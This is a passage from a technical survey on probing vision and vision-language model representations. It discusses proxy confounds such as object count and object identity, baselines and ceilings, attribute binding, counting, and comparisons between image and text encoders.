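An encoder that retained nothing about where the objects are could reach this score. In a real layout, pairs that share an object are not quite independent, which adds variance that the number of objects can't explain and lowers the floor somewhat. But if the representation lets the probe fit a separate prediction for each number of objects, instead of a straight line in n, the two scores rise to 1.00 and 0.77.

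More specific relations have other proxies. In the original rows, the number of objects predicts the number of pairs with a red object left of a blue one with an R-squared of only 0.13. The counts of red and blue objects are better predictors, because a row with r red and b blue objects has r × b red–blue pairs, and on average the red object is on the left in half of them. A probe that could multiply the two counts would reach 0.57 without any information about order, and a linear probe on the same counts would reach 0.33.

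### Finding out which factor a probe relies on

Neuroscientists have the same problem when they predict what a person sees or does from brain activity. Whenever the target is correlated with another variable, the source of a good score is ambiguous (*How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, 2019).

One check is to score each probe against the labels of every other factor. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) does this for probes on language models and expects chance scores on unrelated concepts. In the invented scenes, the true labels are correlated, so chance is the wrong comparison. A perfect probe for red would get a balanced accuracy of 0.58 on "contains a cube". A probe fitted to red that relied only on the number of objects would get 0.68 on cubes, slightly more than its 0.66 on red.

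Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025) found a real case of this in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*. They gave language models questions about well-known people and fitted probes to the models' internal vectors. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe for the year a person started working predicted birth years more accurately than the probe for birth year did.

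To separate the two attributes, they used partial correlation. Let z be the factor the researcher wants, ẑ the probe's prediction and q the suspected proxy. Then

r(ẑ, z | q) = [r(ẑ, z) − r(ẑ, q) r(z, q)] / √[(1 − r(ẑ, q)²)(1 − r(z, q)²)],

where each r on the right is an ordinary correlation, here between ranks. The result is the correlation that remains between prediction and target after adjusting both for the proxy. For the probe of first working year, it was below 0.2 when the researchers adjusted for birth year. The same probe's correlation with birth year, adjusted for first working year, was above 0.4. The birth-year probe showed the opposite pattern, with a peak above 0.3 for its own attribute and less than 0.2 for the other. Takagi and colleagues conclude that the model encodes birth year more strongly and that its information about working life is entangled with it.

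These checks work only for proxies that the researcher has thought of and measured. A probe's false positives can suggest others. *Probing the Probes* (2025) collects 50 examples that a probe wrongly identifies as containing a concept, and fits a second probe to detect examples like them. It reports that accurate concept probes often rely heavily on features that accompany a concept without being necessary to it. False positives are easy to investigate in generated scenes, because the experimenter can look up which factors the misclassified scenes share.

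### Changing the scenes

If every scene has three objects, knowing the number of objects doesn't help a probe. The floor for horizontal pairs falls from 0.73 to zero, and predicting whether red is present from the number of objects is no better than always guessing that it is. The result then applies only to scenes with three objects, although the experimenter can repeat the test for two, four and five. She also can't probe the total number of pairs, because it is always three.

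Fixing the number of objects in a scene can strengthen other correlations, because every red object then takes a place that a blue one could have had. The correlation between "contains red" and "contains blue" goes from −0.06 in the original scenes to −0.22 in scenes of three objects. Fixing the number also doesn't stop the presence of red from serving as a proxy for the number of red objects, which it still predicts with an R-squared of 0.73.

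A probe for the number of objects can also succeed by reading a proxy. If all objects have the same size, the total area they cover is proportional to their number. *NumerosityVLM* (2026), a set of test pictures for vision-language models, therefore includes a condition that fixes the total area at 250,000 pixels. Each of the n objects then covers 250,000/n pixels, so the size of any one object is enough to work out n. Another condition fixes the perimeter of the region that contains the objects, so crowding increases with their number. Each condition removes one proxy but creates another, so a probe would have to succeed across several conditions before its score could count as evidence that the representation retains number.

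*Computer Vision Modeling of the Development of Geometric and Numerical Concepts* (2025) fixes the total area at one of five levels, from 103 to 518 pixels, for pictures with one to nine items. Pooling those levels makes item size a weaker proxy for the number of items, because an item of about 104 pixels could be alone in a picture at the lowest level or one of five at the highest.

Balancing is a milder change than fixing. For each number of objects, the experimenter keeps as many scenes with red as without, so the number of objects predicts red no better than a coin flip. The scenes still range from one object to five. Balancing discards about a third of the scenes, including half of those with one object and slightly more than half of those with five.

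The loss can be more serious when researchers can't generate more data. *Confounds in neuroimaging* discusses models that predict a person's strength from brain data, where sex is a proxy because men and women differ in strength. Matching men and women on strength would discard much of the data from the strongest and weakest people, which reduces statistical power and narrows the range of strengths the model learns from. An experimenter with a scene generator can draw more of the rare scenes instead, but she has to balance for each target separately, and balancing one can disturb another. After balancing for red, half of the single objects are red, so the share that are blue falls from a quarter to a sixth.

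### Measuring what the representation adds

The experimenter can also keep the scenes unchanged and measure how much the representation adds to the proxies. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls the score available from simple information the floor and the best score available from the full input the ceiling. The share of the gap between them that a probe recovers is the rescaled improvement defined earlier, with the floor as the baseline and the ceiling in place of a perfect score.

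Suppose a probe for the number of horizontal pairs reaches 0.80, and the picture shows every object clearly, so the ceiling is 1. The probe recovers 0.073 of the 0.273 between the linear floor of 0.727 and the ceiling, or about 27%. But if the probe could have fitted each number of objects separately, the floor is 0.767 and the share is 14%. A researcher should therefore fit the proxies flexibly when computing the floor, for example by entering the number of objects as five yes-or-no columns as well as a single number.

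The ceiling matters when a factor is partly invisible, like the facing direction in SVG-World, which has a limit of 0.94. It matters more when comparing two sets of data. Garg trained transformers to combine the results of several studies, which requires estimating how much the studies truly differ. On a new kind of data, the probe's R-squared for a quantity that depends on this estimate fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe recovered 78% of the gap before the change and 82% after it. Most of the drop occurred because the new data was less informative.

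Garg also computed floors for published probes of language models, including a set that predicted the coordinates of places from a model's internal vectors. For places around the world, predictions from short sequences of letters in the place names alone reached an R-squared of 0.61, and the published probes recovered most of the remaining gap. For places in New York City, the floor was 0.33, with an interval from 0.29 to 0.37, and the published scores were 0.22 and 0.36. Borough names and street numbers could account for these New York scores, so the scores are not evidence that the model has a map of the city.

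Another case was a small model trained on move lists from Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs. A baseline that used only who had placed each disc, ignoring flips, predicted the state of a square with 80% accuracy. A linear probe for black, white or empty scored 74%, which is below that baseline. When the target was whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, a linear probe reached 99%, against a baseline of 81%. Both targets describe the same board, but only the second result is good evidence that the model linearly encodes the effect of flips.

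Subtracting a floor from the probe's own score can understate what the representation adds, as the example of the midpoint between two figures showed. Conditional probing avoids this. With the proxies as the baseline, its gain becomes a share of what they leave unexplained:

added share = [R²(proxies and representation) − R²(proxies)] / [1 − R²(proxies)].

Giving the probe word vectors along with a layer can change the conclusion about what that layer retains. *Conditional probing* reports that, for parts of speech, the first and second layers of the language model ELMo beat the model's plain word vectors by 0.20 and 0.16 bits. When the probe also receives the word vectors, the layers add 0.22 and 0.20 bits. Much of the apparent decline from the first layer to the second was therefore a loss of information about which word it was.

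Here the experimenter reports only the improvement over the proxies, so the model can take them as inputs. *Confounds in neuroimaging* advises against such inputs because they contain exactly the information the model should not use, which is sound advice for building a predictor.

The drawback of this method is that it credits the proxies with all the information they share with the factor. An encoder that counts red objects perfectly also retains whether there are any, so with presence as the proxy, it raises R-squared by only 0.31, from a floor of 0.69 to 1. The added share is still 1, because 0.31 is all that was left to gain. R-squared can therefore rise only slightly even when the encoder does count, so the researcher should report the full score and the floor next to the added share.

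### New combinations and matched pairs

Testing a probe on new combinations of attributes shows whether it relies on an attribute that happened to occur with its target in training. For example, a researcher could fit a probe for red on red cubes and blue spheres, then test it on red spheres and blue cubes. A probe that relied only on shape would get every test scene wrong.

Uselis and colleagues describe the smallest such training set. It has one anchor, and every other member differs from the anchor in exactly one factor. If single objects come in four colours and three shapes and the anchor is a red cube, the set also contains the blue, green and yellow cubes, the red sphere and the red cylinder. The other six of the twelve combinations are left for testing. The test is demanding because every object in the training set that isn't red is a cube.

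A good score on the new combinations is strong evidence against that proxy. A bad score is harder to interpret, because the probe may have relied on the wrong attribute, or the encoder may represent a blue sphere in a way that doesn't follow from how it represents blue cubes and red spheres. The test also doesn't remove other proxies. For example, if the new scenes still have between one and five objects, the number of objects predicts "contains red" as well as before.

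Matched pairs control for more, because anything that stays the same within a pair can't help tell its two pictures apart. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses simple pictures in which one shape is above, below, left or right of the centre. It tests recognition by changing the shape while keeping the colour and position, and location by moving the shape and changing nothing else.

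Relations are harder to isolate because changing one means moving a shape. In the pictures used for relations, the second shape is always at the centre, so the first shape's position determines the relation between them. A probe could therefore get the relation right from that position alone. If the second shape's position also varied, the first shape's position would no longer determine the relation.

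Mirror images are a simple way to control for colour counts when probing for "red left of blue". Reversing a row keeps every colour count the same but reverses the order of each red–blue pair. Colour counts can't predict the difference between a row and its mirror image, so scoring the probe on that difference lowers the floor from 0.57 to zero.

Matched pairs of photographs take a lot of work to make. Zhou started from 723 photographs to make the near and far construction scenes described earlier. An automatic pipeline cut out a worker, removed all the others and pasted the cutout into two copies of the scene. Of the first 500 pairs, only 80 passed a manual check. Most of the rejected pairs had a worker too small to identify, so Zhou pasted in larger ones and checked again, ending with 355 usable pairs. Editing can also leave traces, so he assembled a separate set of 140 unedited photographs.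 Each contains both a worker and an excavator, so their joint presence doesn't distinguish dangerous scenes from safe ones.

### Colour from grey photographs

In the invented scenes, a cube is equally likely to have any of the four colours, but most things in photographs have typical colours. A probe could predict "yellow" from a representation of a black-and-white photograph of a banana, using the object's identity as a proxy for its colour. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) measured how well this works. They collected up to five photographs each of 708 kinds of object and labelled each kind with one of ten typical colours.

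To remove the visible colour, they first replaced each pixel's three colour values with a single brightness value. Brightness still gives some indication of colour, since yellow things tend to be brighter than blue ones, so they then applied histogram equalisation, which spreads each picture's brightness values over the whole available range. For the base version of DINOv2, the best colour probe scored 77.0% on the original photographs, 48.6% on the grey ones and 43.8% after equalisation. Simple brightness cues therefore explain about five points of the score on grey photographs.

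Across five encoders, the best layers scored between 40.2% and 43.8% on the equalised photographs, 33 to 40 points lower than on the originals. Always guessing white, the most common colour, would score 14.0%. The researchers kept all photographs of the same kind of object together when splitting the data, so a probe tested on bananas had not been trained on any.

To check whether some trace of the visible colour had survived the processing, Chen and colleagues used pairs of pictures that show the same object in its usual colour and in an unusual one, such as a blue strawberry. After the same processing, probes predicted the unusual colour barely better than its baseline. They predicted the typical colour well above its baseline from both pictures, which is good evidence that the remaining signal comes from what the object is.

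Object identity was available to the probes. In larger versions of CLIP and SigLIP, linear probes identified the correct object from 708 kinds in 64% to 73% of equalised photographs, against 0.14% by chance. Chen and colleagues also compared the colour probe's prediction with the typical colour of the object predicted by the object probe, whether or not that object was correct. In the later layers of four of the five encoders, the two colours matched in about 55% to 65% of cases. Since the colour probes were right in at most 44% of cases, both probes must often have been wrong together.

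However, the colour probe doesn't seem to need information about the exact kind of object. Chen and colleagues repeated the test on a CLIP encoder before and after its training as part of mPLUG-Owl, a vision-language model. The object probe fell from 64.4% to 7.0%, but the colour probe fell only from 43.0% to 30.8%, still about twice the baseline. Broader similarities between objects could explain this. If an encoder gives lemons and daffodils similar vectors to bananas, a probe can predict yellow for a banana even if the encoder hasn't stored a colour for it. Chen and colleagues don't treat object identity as a flaw in their test, because they claim only that typical colour can be decoded through information about objects.

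The same processing would be a useful check on generated scenes, where objects have no typical colours. On grey versions of the invented scenes, a probe for "contains red" should score no better than the 66.7% it could reach from the number of objects alone. A higher score would mean that brightness still carried information about colour. This could easily happen in scenes with several objects, because equalisation preserves the order of brightness within a picture, so a yellow cube would still be brighter than a blue one beside it.

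## Counts, relations and binding in scenes with several objects

When a scene contains several objects, the encoder still outputs a single vector. That vector has no separate part for each object, so detecting red with a probe doesn't show which object is red. An encoder can also lose the binding between colours and shapes, and probes for presence or counts can't detect this loss.

### Two scenes with the same attributes

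A picture of a red cube and a blue sphere has the same presence and count targets as a picture of a blue cube and a red sphere, because each contains one red object, one blue object, one cube and one sphere. A probe could predict all of these targets perfectly even if the encoder gave both pictures the same vector.

A target that separates the pictures has to combine two attributes of the same object:

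N(red cube) = r₁c₁ + r₂c₂ + … + rₙcₙ,

where rᵢ is 1 if object i is red and cᵢ is 1 if it is a cube. The first picture contains one red cube and the second contains none. This attribute-pair count doesn't depend on the order in which the program lists the objects.

If the objects stand in a row, their positions add further targets:

| Row, left to right | Red, blue, cube, sphere | Red cubes | Red left of blue | Red cube left of blue sphere |
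| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| red cube, blue sphere | one of each | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| blue sphere, red cube | one of each | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| blue cube, red sphere | one of each | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| red sphere, blue cube | one of each | 0 | 1 | 0 |

"Red left of blue" has the same value in the first and last rows, although the shapes have changed places. Predicting it requires linking colours to positions, but not to shapes. Predicting the last column requires both links.

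Whether any probe can recover the pairing depends on how the encoder combines the attributes. Suppose it simply adds up one vector per attribute:

h = u(red) + u(cube) + u(blue) + u(sphere).

If a representation only adds together a vector for each attribute in the scene, a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere has the same sum as a picture of a blue cube and a red sphere, so even a powerful nonlinear probe couldn't tell them apart. If each object's vector also depends on which attributes occur together in that object, the two pictures can have different sums, and a linear probe may be able to separate them.

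### Probes for whole objects

Uselis and colleagues tested this in their study of binding. They used CLEVR-style scenes with two objects drawn from eight colours and three shapes, and photorealistic scenes with two animals drawn from twelve colours and eight species. Besides the attribute probes described earlier, they trained an object probe with one output for every combination, 24 for the CLEVR scenes and 96 for the animals. A scene counts as correct only if both its objects get higher outputs than every absent combination. A random ranking would be correct for one in 276 CLEVR scenes with two different objects, and for one in 4,560 animal scenes.

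| Scenes | Encoder | Attributes | Whole objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLEVR | CLIP | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| CLEVR | DINOv2 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Animals | CLIP | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Animals | DINOv2 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Animals | CLIP, untrained | 0.78 | 0.71 |

Random ranking is too weak a baseline here. A better one is the highest score a probe could reach from the list of attributes alone, which can be worked out from the number of scenes. There are 7,392 animal scenes, which equals 12 × 8 × 11 × 7, the number of ordered pairs that differ in both colour and species, so every scene has a twin in which the animals have exchanged colours. An encoder that retained only the list would give both twins the same vector, so the probe could get at most one of them right, or 0.50 overall. The 576 CLEVR scenes equal 24 × 24, so they include 240 in which the objects share a colour or a shape. The list determines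 the objects in those scenes, which raises the limit to 0.71.

All the scores for trained encoders are above these limits, so their vectors contain information about pairing. But the untrained copy of CLIP also exceeds its limit, by 0.21, so a good part of this information is available before any training. Small differences between encoders deserve little weight, since the paper gives CLIP's object score on the animal scenes as 0.88 in one place and 0.96 in another. Its description of the probes also doesn't mention separate training and test scenes. This matters most for CLEVR, where a probe with 512 weights per output could nearly memorise the 576 scenes. Memorising the 7,392 animal scenes would be much harder.

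Uselis and colleagues then asked why a linear probe can recover the objects. They estimated a vector for each object at each position by averaging the representations of all scenes that contain the object there. Sums of two such vectors explained 84% of the variance in CLIP's representations of the animal scenes, while sums of attribute vectors explained 71%. The information specific to combinations therefore accounts for a fairly small part of the variance, but a probe can still use it, as in the earlier example of the ball and the background.

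They also subtracted the attribute vectors from each scene's representation and trained new probes on what was left. CLIP's attribute score on the animal scenes fell from 0.95 to 0.06, but its object score fell only from 0.88 to 0.73. The remaining representation still carried colour information, because anyone who knows which objects are present also knows their colours. The attribute probe missed it because a linear probe for red needs one direction that all red objects share, and the subtraction removed that direction. The object probe has a separate direction for each combination of attributes, so it doesn't depend on a shared one. An experimenter who had probed only for attributes would have wrongly concluded that the colours were gone. The untrained encoder showed the same pattern, with attributes falling from 0.78 to 0.06 and objects from 0.71 to 0.66, so training didn't create this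 structure.

In one of the study's controls, the researchers subtracted the vectors of wrong objects, chosen by a fixed random reassignment, to check that removing just any vector wouldn't have the same effect. But because the reassignment is fixed, the subtracted vectors still depend on which objects are in the scene, so subtracting them adds information about those objects. This probably explains why, on captions, the control raised an untrained text encoder's object score from 0.59 to 0.93.

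Objects that share an attribute are harder to separate. When one object's vector was replaced with another's in CLIP's representation of a CLEVR scene, probes identified the intended new scene in 98% of cases if the original objects had no attribute in common, and in 77% if they did.

A separate question is whether the vector for a red cube can be predicted from the vectors for other red things and other cubes. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict an encoder's vector from a list of the objects in a scene and their attributes, leaving some objects out of training. They then applied the probes to the vectors predicted for scenes made only of the left-out objects. With the best settings, the probes got the attributes right in 97% of scenes for CLIP and in all of them for DINOv2, but got the objects right in only 17% and 10%. Two other kinds of predictor did no better. The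 researchers suggest that CLIP may have trouble matching objects between pictures and captions because no simple rule gives the vector for a new combination of attributes.

A single vector can represent pairing more systematically, though. The same researchers trained their own pairs of encoders on symbolic scenes with up to two objects and tested them only on objects missing from training. With 400 possible objects, the encoders had to be trained on about half before they reliably recognised the rest. With 125,000, performance improved from below chance to nearly perfect as the share used in training rose from 30% to 40%. A formula that multiplies attribute vectors together predicted these encoders' scene vectors well, but one that only adds them could not reproduce the pairing.

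### When the target needs an order

A regression target such as "skin hue of the first face" depends on which object comes first, a question that an object probe avoids. If the program lists two faces in random order, nothing in the picture shows which is first, so the best prediction is the average of their hues. With independent hues of variance σ², the squared error of that prediction averages σ²/2, so R-squared can't exceed 0.50 even for a perfect encoder. The experimenter therefore has to choose an order that is visible in the picture.

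Kutluozen and colleagues extended their single-face benchmark to pictures of two cartoon faces, which can appear anywhere and are each described by 15 independently chosen numbers. They ordered the faces from left to right. R-squared stayed below about 0.45 for all 30 targets, even with trained DINOv3. As with single faces, the untrained encoder did just as well as the trained one on position, size and skin colour but failed on the details of the eyes and mouth, which the trained encoder recovered only partially. They conclude that neither encoder reliably binds attributes to objects under a single linear readout.

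The scores provide no evidence of binding. An encoder that retained only the sum of the two skin hues, and not which face had which, would allow an R-squared of 0.50 for each face. But losing the pairing between faces and attributes can't be the only problem. If the horizontal positions of the faces are independent and evenly spread, their sum alone predicts the left face's position with an R-squared of 0.75. DINOv3 scored well below that, so a linear probe couldn't recover even the sum accurately.

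Fitting a probe to the sum would distinguish these two failures. If probes predict the sum almost perfectly but each face's value only at 0.50, the encoder has retained the attribute, but the probes can't recover which value belongs to which face. If they also predict the sum badly, the failure occurs before values are matched to faces.

The order also makes the task harder. Suppose the faces are at horizontal positions 0.50 and 0.51. If the left one moves 0.02 to the right, the faces swap places in the list and all 30 targets can jump, although the picture has hardly changed. Such jumps are hard to predict from the vectors of an encoder that gives similar pictures similar vectors. Leaving out scenes where one face is almost directly above the other would show how much these cases lower the score.

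SVG-World avoids most of this difficulty because each figure moves within its own fixed area. Probes on DINOv3's class token recovered every person's position there with an R-squared of at least 0.82. But each figure's area also identifies it, so these scores are not evidence that the encoder can keep track of figures that move freely.

### Counting up to four

Counting objects requires more information than whether any are present, but it doesn't require their order. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) used a driving simulator to make sets of otherwise identical street scenes with zero to four pedestrians or traffic barrels. The objects stood at one of six distances, from 5 to 50 metres. The researchers fitted a separate linear probe for each distance at every layer of five small vision-language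 models, one of them in two versions. They tested the probes on a simulated town that was not in the training scenes.

Guessing whether a pedestrian is present is right half the time, but guessing among five possible counts is right only a fifth of the time. To compare the two tasks, Theodoridis and colleagues used corrected accuracy, the share of the possible improvement over guessing that a probe achieves, with negative values set to zero. For example, a count accuracy of 74.4% becomes 0.68. The table gives the corrected accuracies at 5 metres, from the worst of the six model versions to the best.

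| Target | End of image encoder | End of language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian present | 0.86–1.00 | 0.90–1.00 |
| Number of pedestrians | 0.52–0.68 | 0.78–0.86 |
| Number of barrels | 0.67–0.93 | 0.95–0.98 |

Counts were harder to read than presence at the end of the image encoder, but most of the gap closed inside the language model, mainly in a few middle layers. In Ovis2.5, with pedestrians at 10 metres, corrected accuracy rose from 0.68 at layer 12 of the language model to 0.88 at layer 16. By then the model had received the question "How many pedestrians are ahead?", whereas the image encoder had processed only the picture. The comparison is therefore between a general-purpose representation and one that the model has already adapted to the question.

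Scores fell with distance, and the gap between near and far scenes arose in the image encoder. At 30 metres a barrel fits in a box of 34 by 43 pixels, less than 0.1% of the picture. The image encoder probes used the average of all the patch vectors, so a few patches with barrels had little influence on the result. Barrels were still slightly easier to count than pedestrians, which the researchers attribute to the barrels standing in neat rows, while pedestrians can overlap.

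Probes for object count may partly rely on the total area the objects cover, since objects of the same kind appear similar in size at a fixed distance. Testing a probe trained at one distance on scenes from another would help to distinguish count from area, because four pedestrians at 10 metres cover roughly as much of the picture as one at 5 metres.

A test on real photographs gives some evidence that the probes don't rely on area alone. The probes for pedestrians at 5 metres counted correctly in 61.5% to 90.4% of 52 photographs with pedestrians between 2.5 and 7.5 metres away, whose apparent sizes therefore varied considerably. With so few photographs, the lowest score has a 95% interval from about 48% to 74%.

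### Why larger counts are harder

Theodoridis and colleagues stopped at four, so their results don't show whether a probe could read a count of twenty. A simple calculation shows why it would probably be much less exact. Suppose each object adds 1 on average to some weighted sum of the representation, with a standard deviation of 0.2 because objects differ in size, lighting and overlap. If these variations are independent, the sum for n objects has a standard deviation of 0.2√n, while neighbouring counts stay 1 apart. Rounding the sum to the nearest whole number then gives these results:

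| Objects | Standard deviation | Exactly right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.20 | 99% |
| 4 | 0.40 | 79% |
| 9 | 0.60 | 60% |
| 25 | 1.00 | 38% |

The probe still estimates the count well, with an R-squared above 0.99 if every count from 0 to 50 is equally likely. Whether large counts are "readable" therefore depends on whether the scoring requires the exact number. The probe by Fedzechkina and colleagues on CLEVR scenes, which have up to ten objects, is consistent with this. Its average error of 0.60 objects was far below the baseline but too large for reliable exact counts.

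Averaging and rescaling can make it harder to recover the number of objects in a crowded scene. If an encoder rescales its output to a fixed length, a feature may reflect the objects' share of the scene instead of their number. Suppose the background contributes as much as four objects, so the share for n objects is n/(n + 4). The first object raises the share from 0 to 0.20, and the fourth from 0.43 to 0.50. The twenty-first raises it only from 0.833 to 0.840, a change that a little noise would hide. Crowded scenes also tend to contain smaller objects that overlap more.

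### Relations and averaged patches

An average of patch vectors contains information about where things are only if the patches themselves encode their positions. Theodoridis and colleagues showed this effect with pictures of a truck that has one of its two blinkers on. When they averaged all the patches, probes on the image encoder could hardly distinguish left from right. When they instead averaged the left and right parts of the picture separately and joined the two results into one longer vector, corrected accuracy at 5 metres reached about 0.85 in Ovis2.5 and 0.73 in Qwen3-VL, which shows that the arrangement of the patches contained information that was lost by averaging them all together.

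The language model could use this arrangement. Corrected accuracy on nearby trucks rose from roughly 0.10 to 0.90 within one or two of its middle layers, even though the probe again received an average over the image, along with the vector at the end of the question. This doesn't happen for every spatial property. Probes at the end of the language model identified a pedestrian's walking direction in only 60.5% to 66.7% of cases at 5 metres, where guessing gives 50%.

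### Arrows, positions and coloured shapes

*Investigating Relational Reasoning in VLMs*, a student project at ETH Zurich, covers presence, pairs and relations in one set of pictures. Its program draws two to five non-overlapping shapes in each picture. Each shape is a circle, square, rectangle or triangle in one of eight colours and three sizes. For each pair, the program compares the centres and records whether one shape is left of, right of, above or below the other. It draws half of these relations as arrows and leaves the rest implicit in the positions.

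The researchers asked the model Qwen3-VL-4B multiple-choice questions about 5,424 pictures, half of them altered copies with one shape or relation missing. They then fitted logistic regressions to the model's attention maps. An attention map records how strongly the model draws on each part of its input, but not what information it finds there. The researchers averaged the maps over heads, the parallel attention calculations within a layer, which discards more detail.

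Probes for the number of shapes did well at every layer. Probes for combinations such as "green square" were better at confirming a combination than at rejecting one. Probes for single shapes and colours had a smaller gap of the same kind. Probes for whether arrows connect objects gave stable scores across layers. Those for an arrow's direction scored close to chance, and those for implicit positions were the weakest. The researchers interpret the gap for combinations as a sign of limited binding and conclude that shapes are easier to read from attention than colours.

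The gap between confirming and rejecting depends heavily on how common the positive cases are. If every number of shapes is equally likely and the program chooses shapes and colours evenly and independently, a given shape appears in 62% of pictures, a given colour in 37%, and a given coloured shape in 10%. Suppose three probes separate positive from negative cases equally well, with bell-shaped outputs whose centres are one standard deviation apart. Each has an AUC of 0.76. Ordinary logistic regression moves its threshold towards the more common answer, which gives:

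| Target | Positive cases | Right on positives | Right on negatives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contains a square | 62% | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Contains green | 37% | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Contains a green square | 10% | 0.05 | 1.00 |

Shape looks much easier to confirm than colour, although the probes are equally good. This difference therefore doesn't support the study's conclusion that attention encodes shapes more reliably, unless it also appears in a score such as AUC or balanced accuracy.

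For colours and combinations, the study's probes were more accurate on positive cases than on negative ones, the opposite of what the table predicts. The researchers wrote the questions from each picture's contents, so a large share of the answers may have been yes, but they don't report how many. If 69% of the answers were yes, an equally good probe would be right on 90% of positive cases and 39% of negative ones. The reported gap could therefore arise without any failure of binding.

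The negative cases are also a poor test of binding unless the researchers select them for it. With the generator's frequencies, only about 15% of the pictures without a green square contain both something green and a square. These pictures, such as one with a green circle and a red square, do test binding. A probe could reject the other 85% from the list of attributes alone.

The result for the number of shapes is more reliable, since always giving the same answer would be right for only about a quarter of pictures. The weak results for arrow direction and implicit position are also credible, because unequal classes usually inflate plain accuracy, but they apply only to averaged attention maps. The model answered 92.1% of the questions about arrow direction correctly, so it must have used the information in a form these probes didn't capture.

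The stable score for arrow connections is harder to assess. The researchers trained a separate probe for each part of the answer, and a probe for an arrow between two particular objects could be right most of the time by always predicting no. They also split the cases into two groups by whether the true answer was positive or negative, but discussed some results as if the split were by whether the model was right or wrong.

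### Choosing a target

Each target allows a different conclusion, provided its score exceeds the floors from the previous section. The last column lists pictures that differ in the target but match in the simpler factors most likely to serve as proxies.

| Target | Example | What a good score requires | Pictures to compare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Presence | Contains red | Whether any object is red | Three objects, with and without a red one |
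| Count | Number of red objects | How many there are, beyond whether there are any | One or two red objects among three, with the same total red area |
| Attribute pair | Contains a red cube | Which colour and shape belong together | Red cube and blue sphere; blue cube and red sphere |
| Relation type | Number of side-by-side pairs | How the objects are arranged, but not which is which | The same two objects, side by side or one above the other |
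| Relation between named objects | Red cube left of blue sphere | Both the pairing and the arrangement | All four rows in this section's first table |

The last target, "red cube left of blue sphere", needs all four rows because a probe that detects only whether red is left of blue can always tell the scene from its mirror image. Over all four rows, that probe still classifies the one positive row and two of the three negative rows correctly, for a balanced accuracy of 0.83. A probe that detects only whether there is a red cube gets the same score. A score of 0.80 on this target would therefore not be evidence that the encoder retained both the pairing and the order.

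## Comparing image and text encoders on the same scenes

Researchers fit separate probes to image and text representations because the numbers in the two vectors have no common meaning. The twelfth number in an image encoder's output might rise with the amount of red while the twelfth number in a text encoder's output does not, and the two vectors may differ in length. Researchers fit one probe for "contains red" to the image vectors and another to the caption vectors, then compare how well the probes do on new scenes.

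Some models process a picture and a caption together, so a factor found in their internal vectors could have come from either input. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) lists separating the two contributions as a particular difficulty of probing such models. The simplest solution is to give the model only the picture or only the caption.

### What has to match

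The pictures and captions should describe the same scenes, and the experimenter should split them by scene, so that neither the picture nor the caption of a test scene appears in training. The image and text probes should be of the same kind, each with its own cross-validated penalty. They should predict the same target, or the experimenter should state how the targets differ. Pictures need raw pixels and an untrained image encoder as baselines, and captions need word counts and an untrained text encoder.

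The study of binding by Uselis and colleagues shows why image and text encoders need separate baselines. They also applied probes to the sums of object vectors described earlier. On captions, CLIP scored 0.99 and an untrained text encoder 0.82. On pictures of animals, CLIP scored 0.98 and an untrained image encoder 0.90. The trained scores are almost equal, but the gap over the untrained encoder is 0.17 for captions and only 0.08 for pictures. This difference doesn't show that training helped the text encoder more, because the captions drew on 400 possible objects and the pictures on 96.

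### Limits set by the caption

A text encoder can retain only what its input contains. Suppose the captions for the invented scenes of coloured shapes left out the colours, as in "a cube, a sphere, a cylinder". A probe could still predict "contains red" with 66.7% accuracy from the number of objects. That score was the baseline for pictures, but it is the highest accuracy any text encoder could allow on these captions. The highest possible R-squared for the number of red objects would be 0.18.

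If a random half of the captions mention the colours, the best possible accuracy for "contains red" is (1 + 0.667)/2, or 0.83. For the number of red objects, the variance left after the number of objects is known averages 0.5625, and it now remains in only half of the scenes:

R² ≤ 1 − (0.5 × 0.5625) / 0.6875 = 0.59.

Coarse words in a caption also limit how well a probe can recover a factor, as the four facing directions did in SVG-World. If a caption gives a uniformly distributed position only as one of five equal ranges, R-squared can't exceed 1 − 1/25, or 0.96.

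*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) uses a vision-language model to write two captions for each CLEVR scene. The model is instructed to give every object's shape, size, colour and position in the dense caption, but only a brief description in the sparse one. The highest accuracy a text probe could reach would therefore differ between the two. Even a dense caption may omit an object or describe it wrongly, so an experimenter would have to check the captions against the scene records to find that limit. The study evaluates shape, count and spatial relations separately by asking models questions, so its scores measure the models' answers rather than what a linear probe could read from their representations.

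### When training captions omit or alter a factor

Captions can also limit an image encoder trained to match pictures to them. A picture shows all the factors, but training doesn't reward the encoder for retaining those that don't help with the match. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, by Cai, Liu and colleagues, works out which factors the encoder retains.

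In their model, a list of factors s determines each scene. The picture depends on all of them and on details m_x that only pictures have, such as camera noise. The caption depends on a selection of the factors, some possibly altered, and on details m_t that only captions have, such as phrasing:

picture = g_x(s, m_x), caption = g_t(s̃, m_t).

Here s̃ is the altered selection. If the scene is a large red cube and the caption is "a blue cube", the caption omits the size, alters the colour and gives the shape correctly. Each alteration occurs at random and affects only some of the captions.

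The two encoders, f_x for pictures and f_t for captions, minimise

E‖f_x(picture) − f_t(caption)‖ − ½ [H(f_x(picture)) + H(f_t(caption))].

The first term is the average distance between a picture's vector and its caption's. H is entropy, which increases as the vectors spread more evenly over the available space. Each encoder outputs n numbers between 0 and 1, where n is the number of factors that captions mention and never alter.

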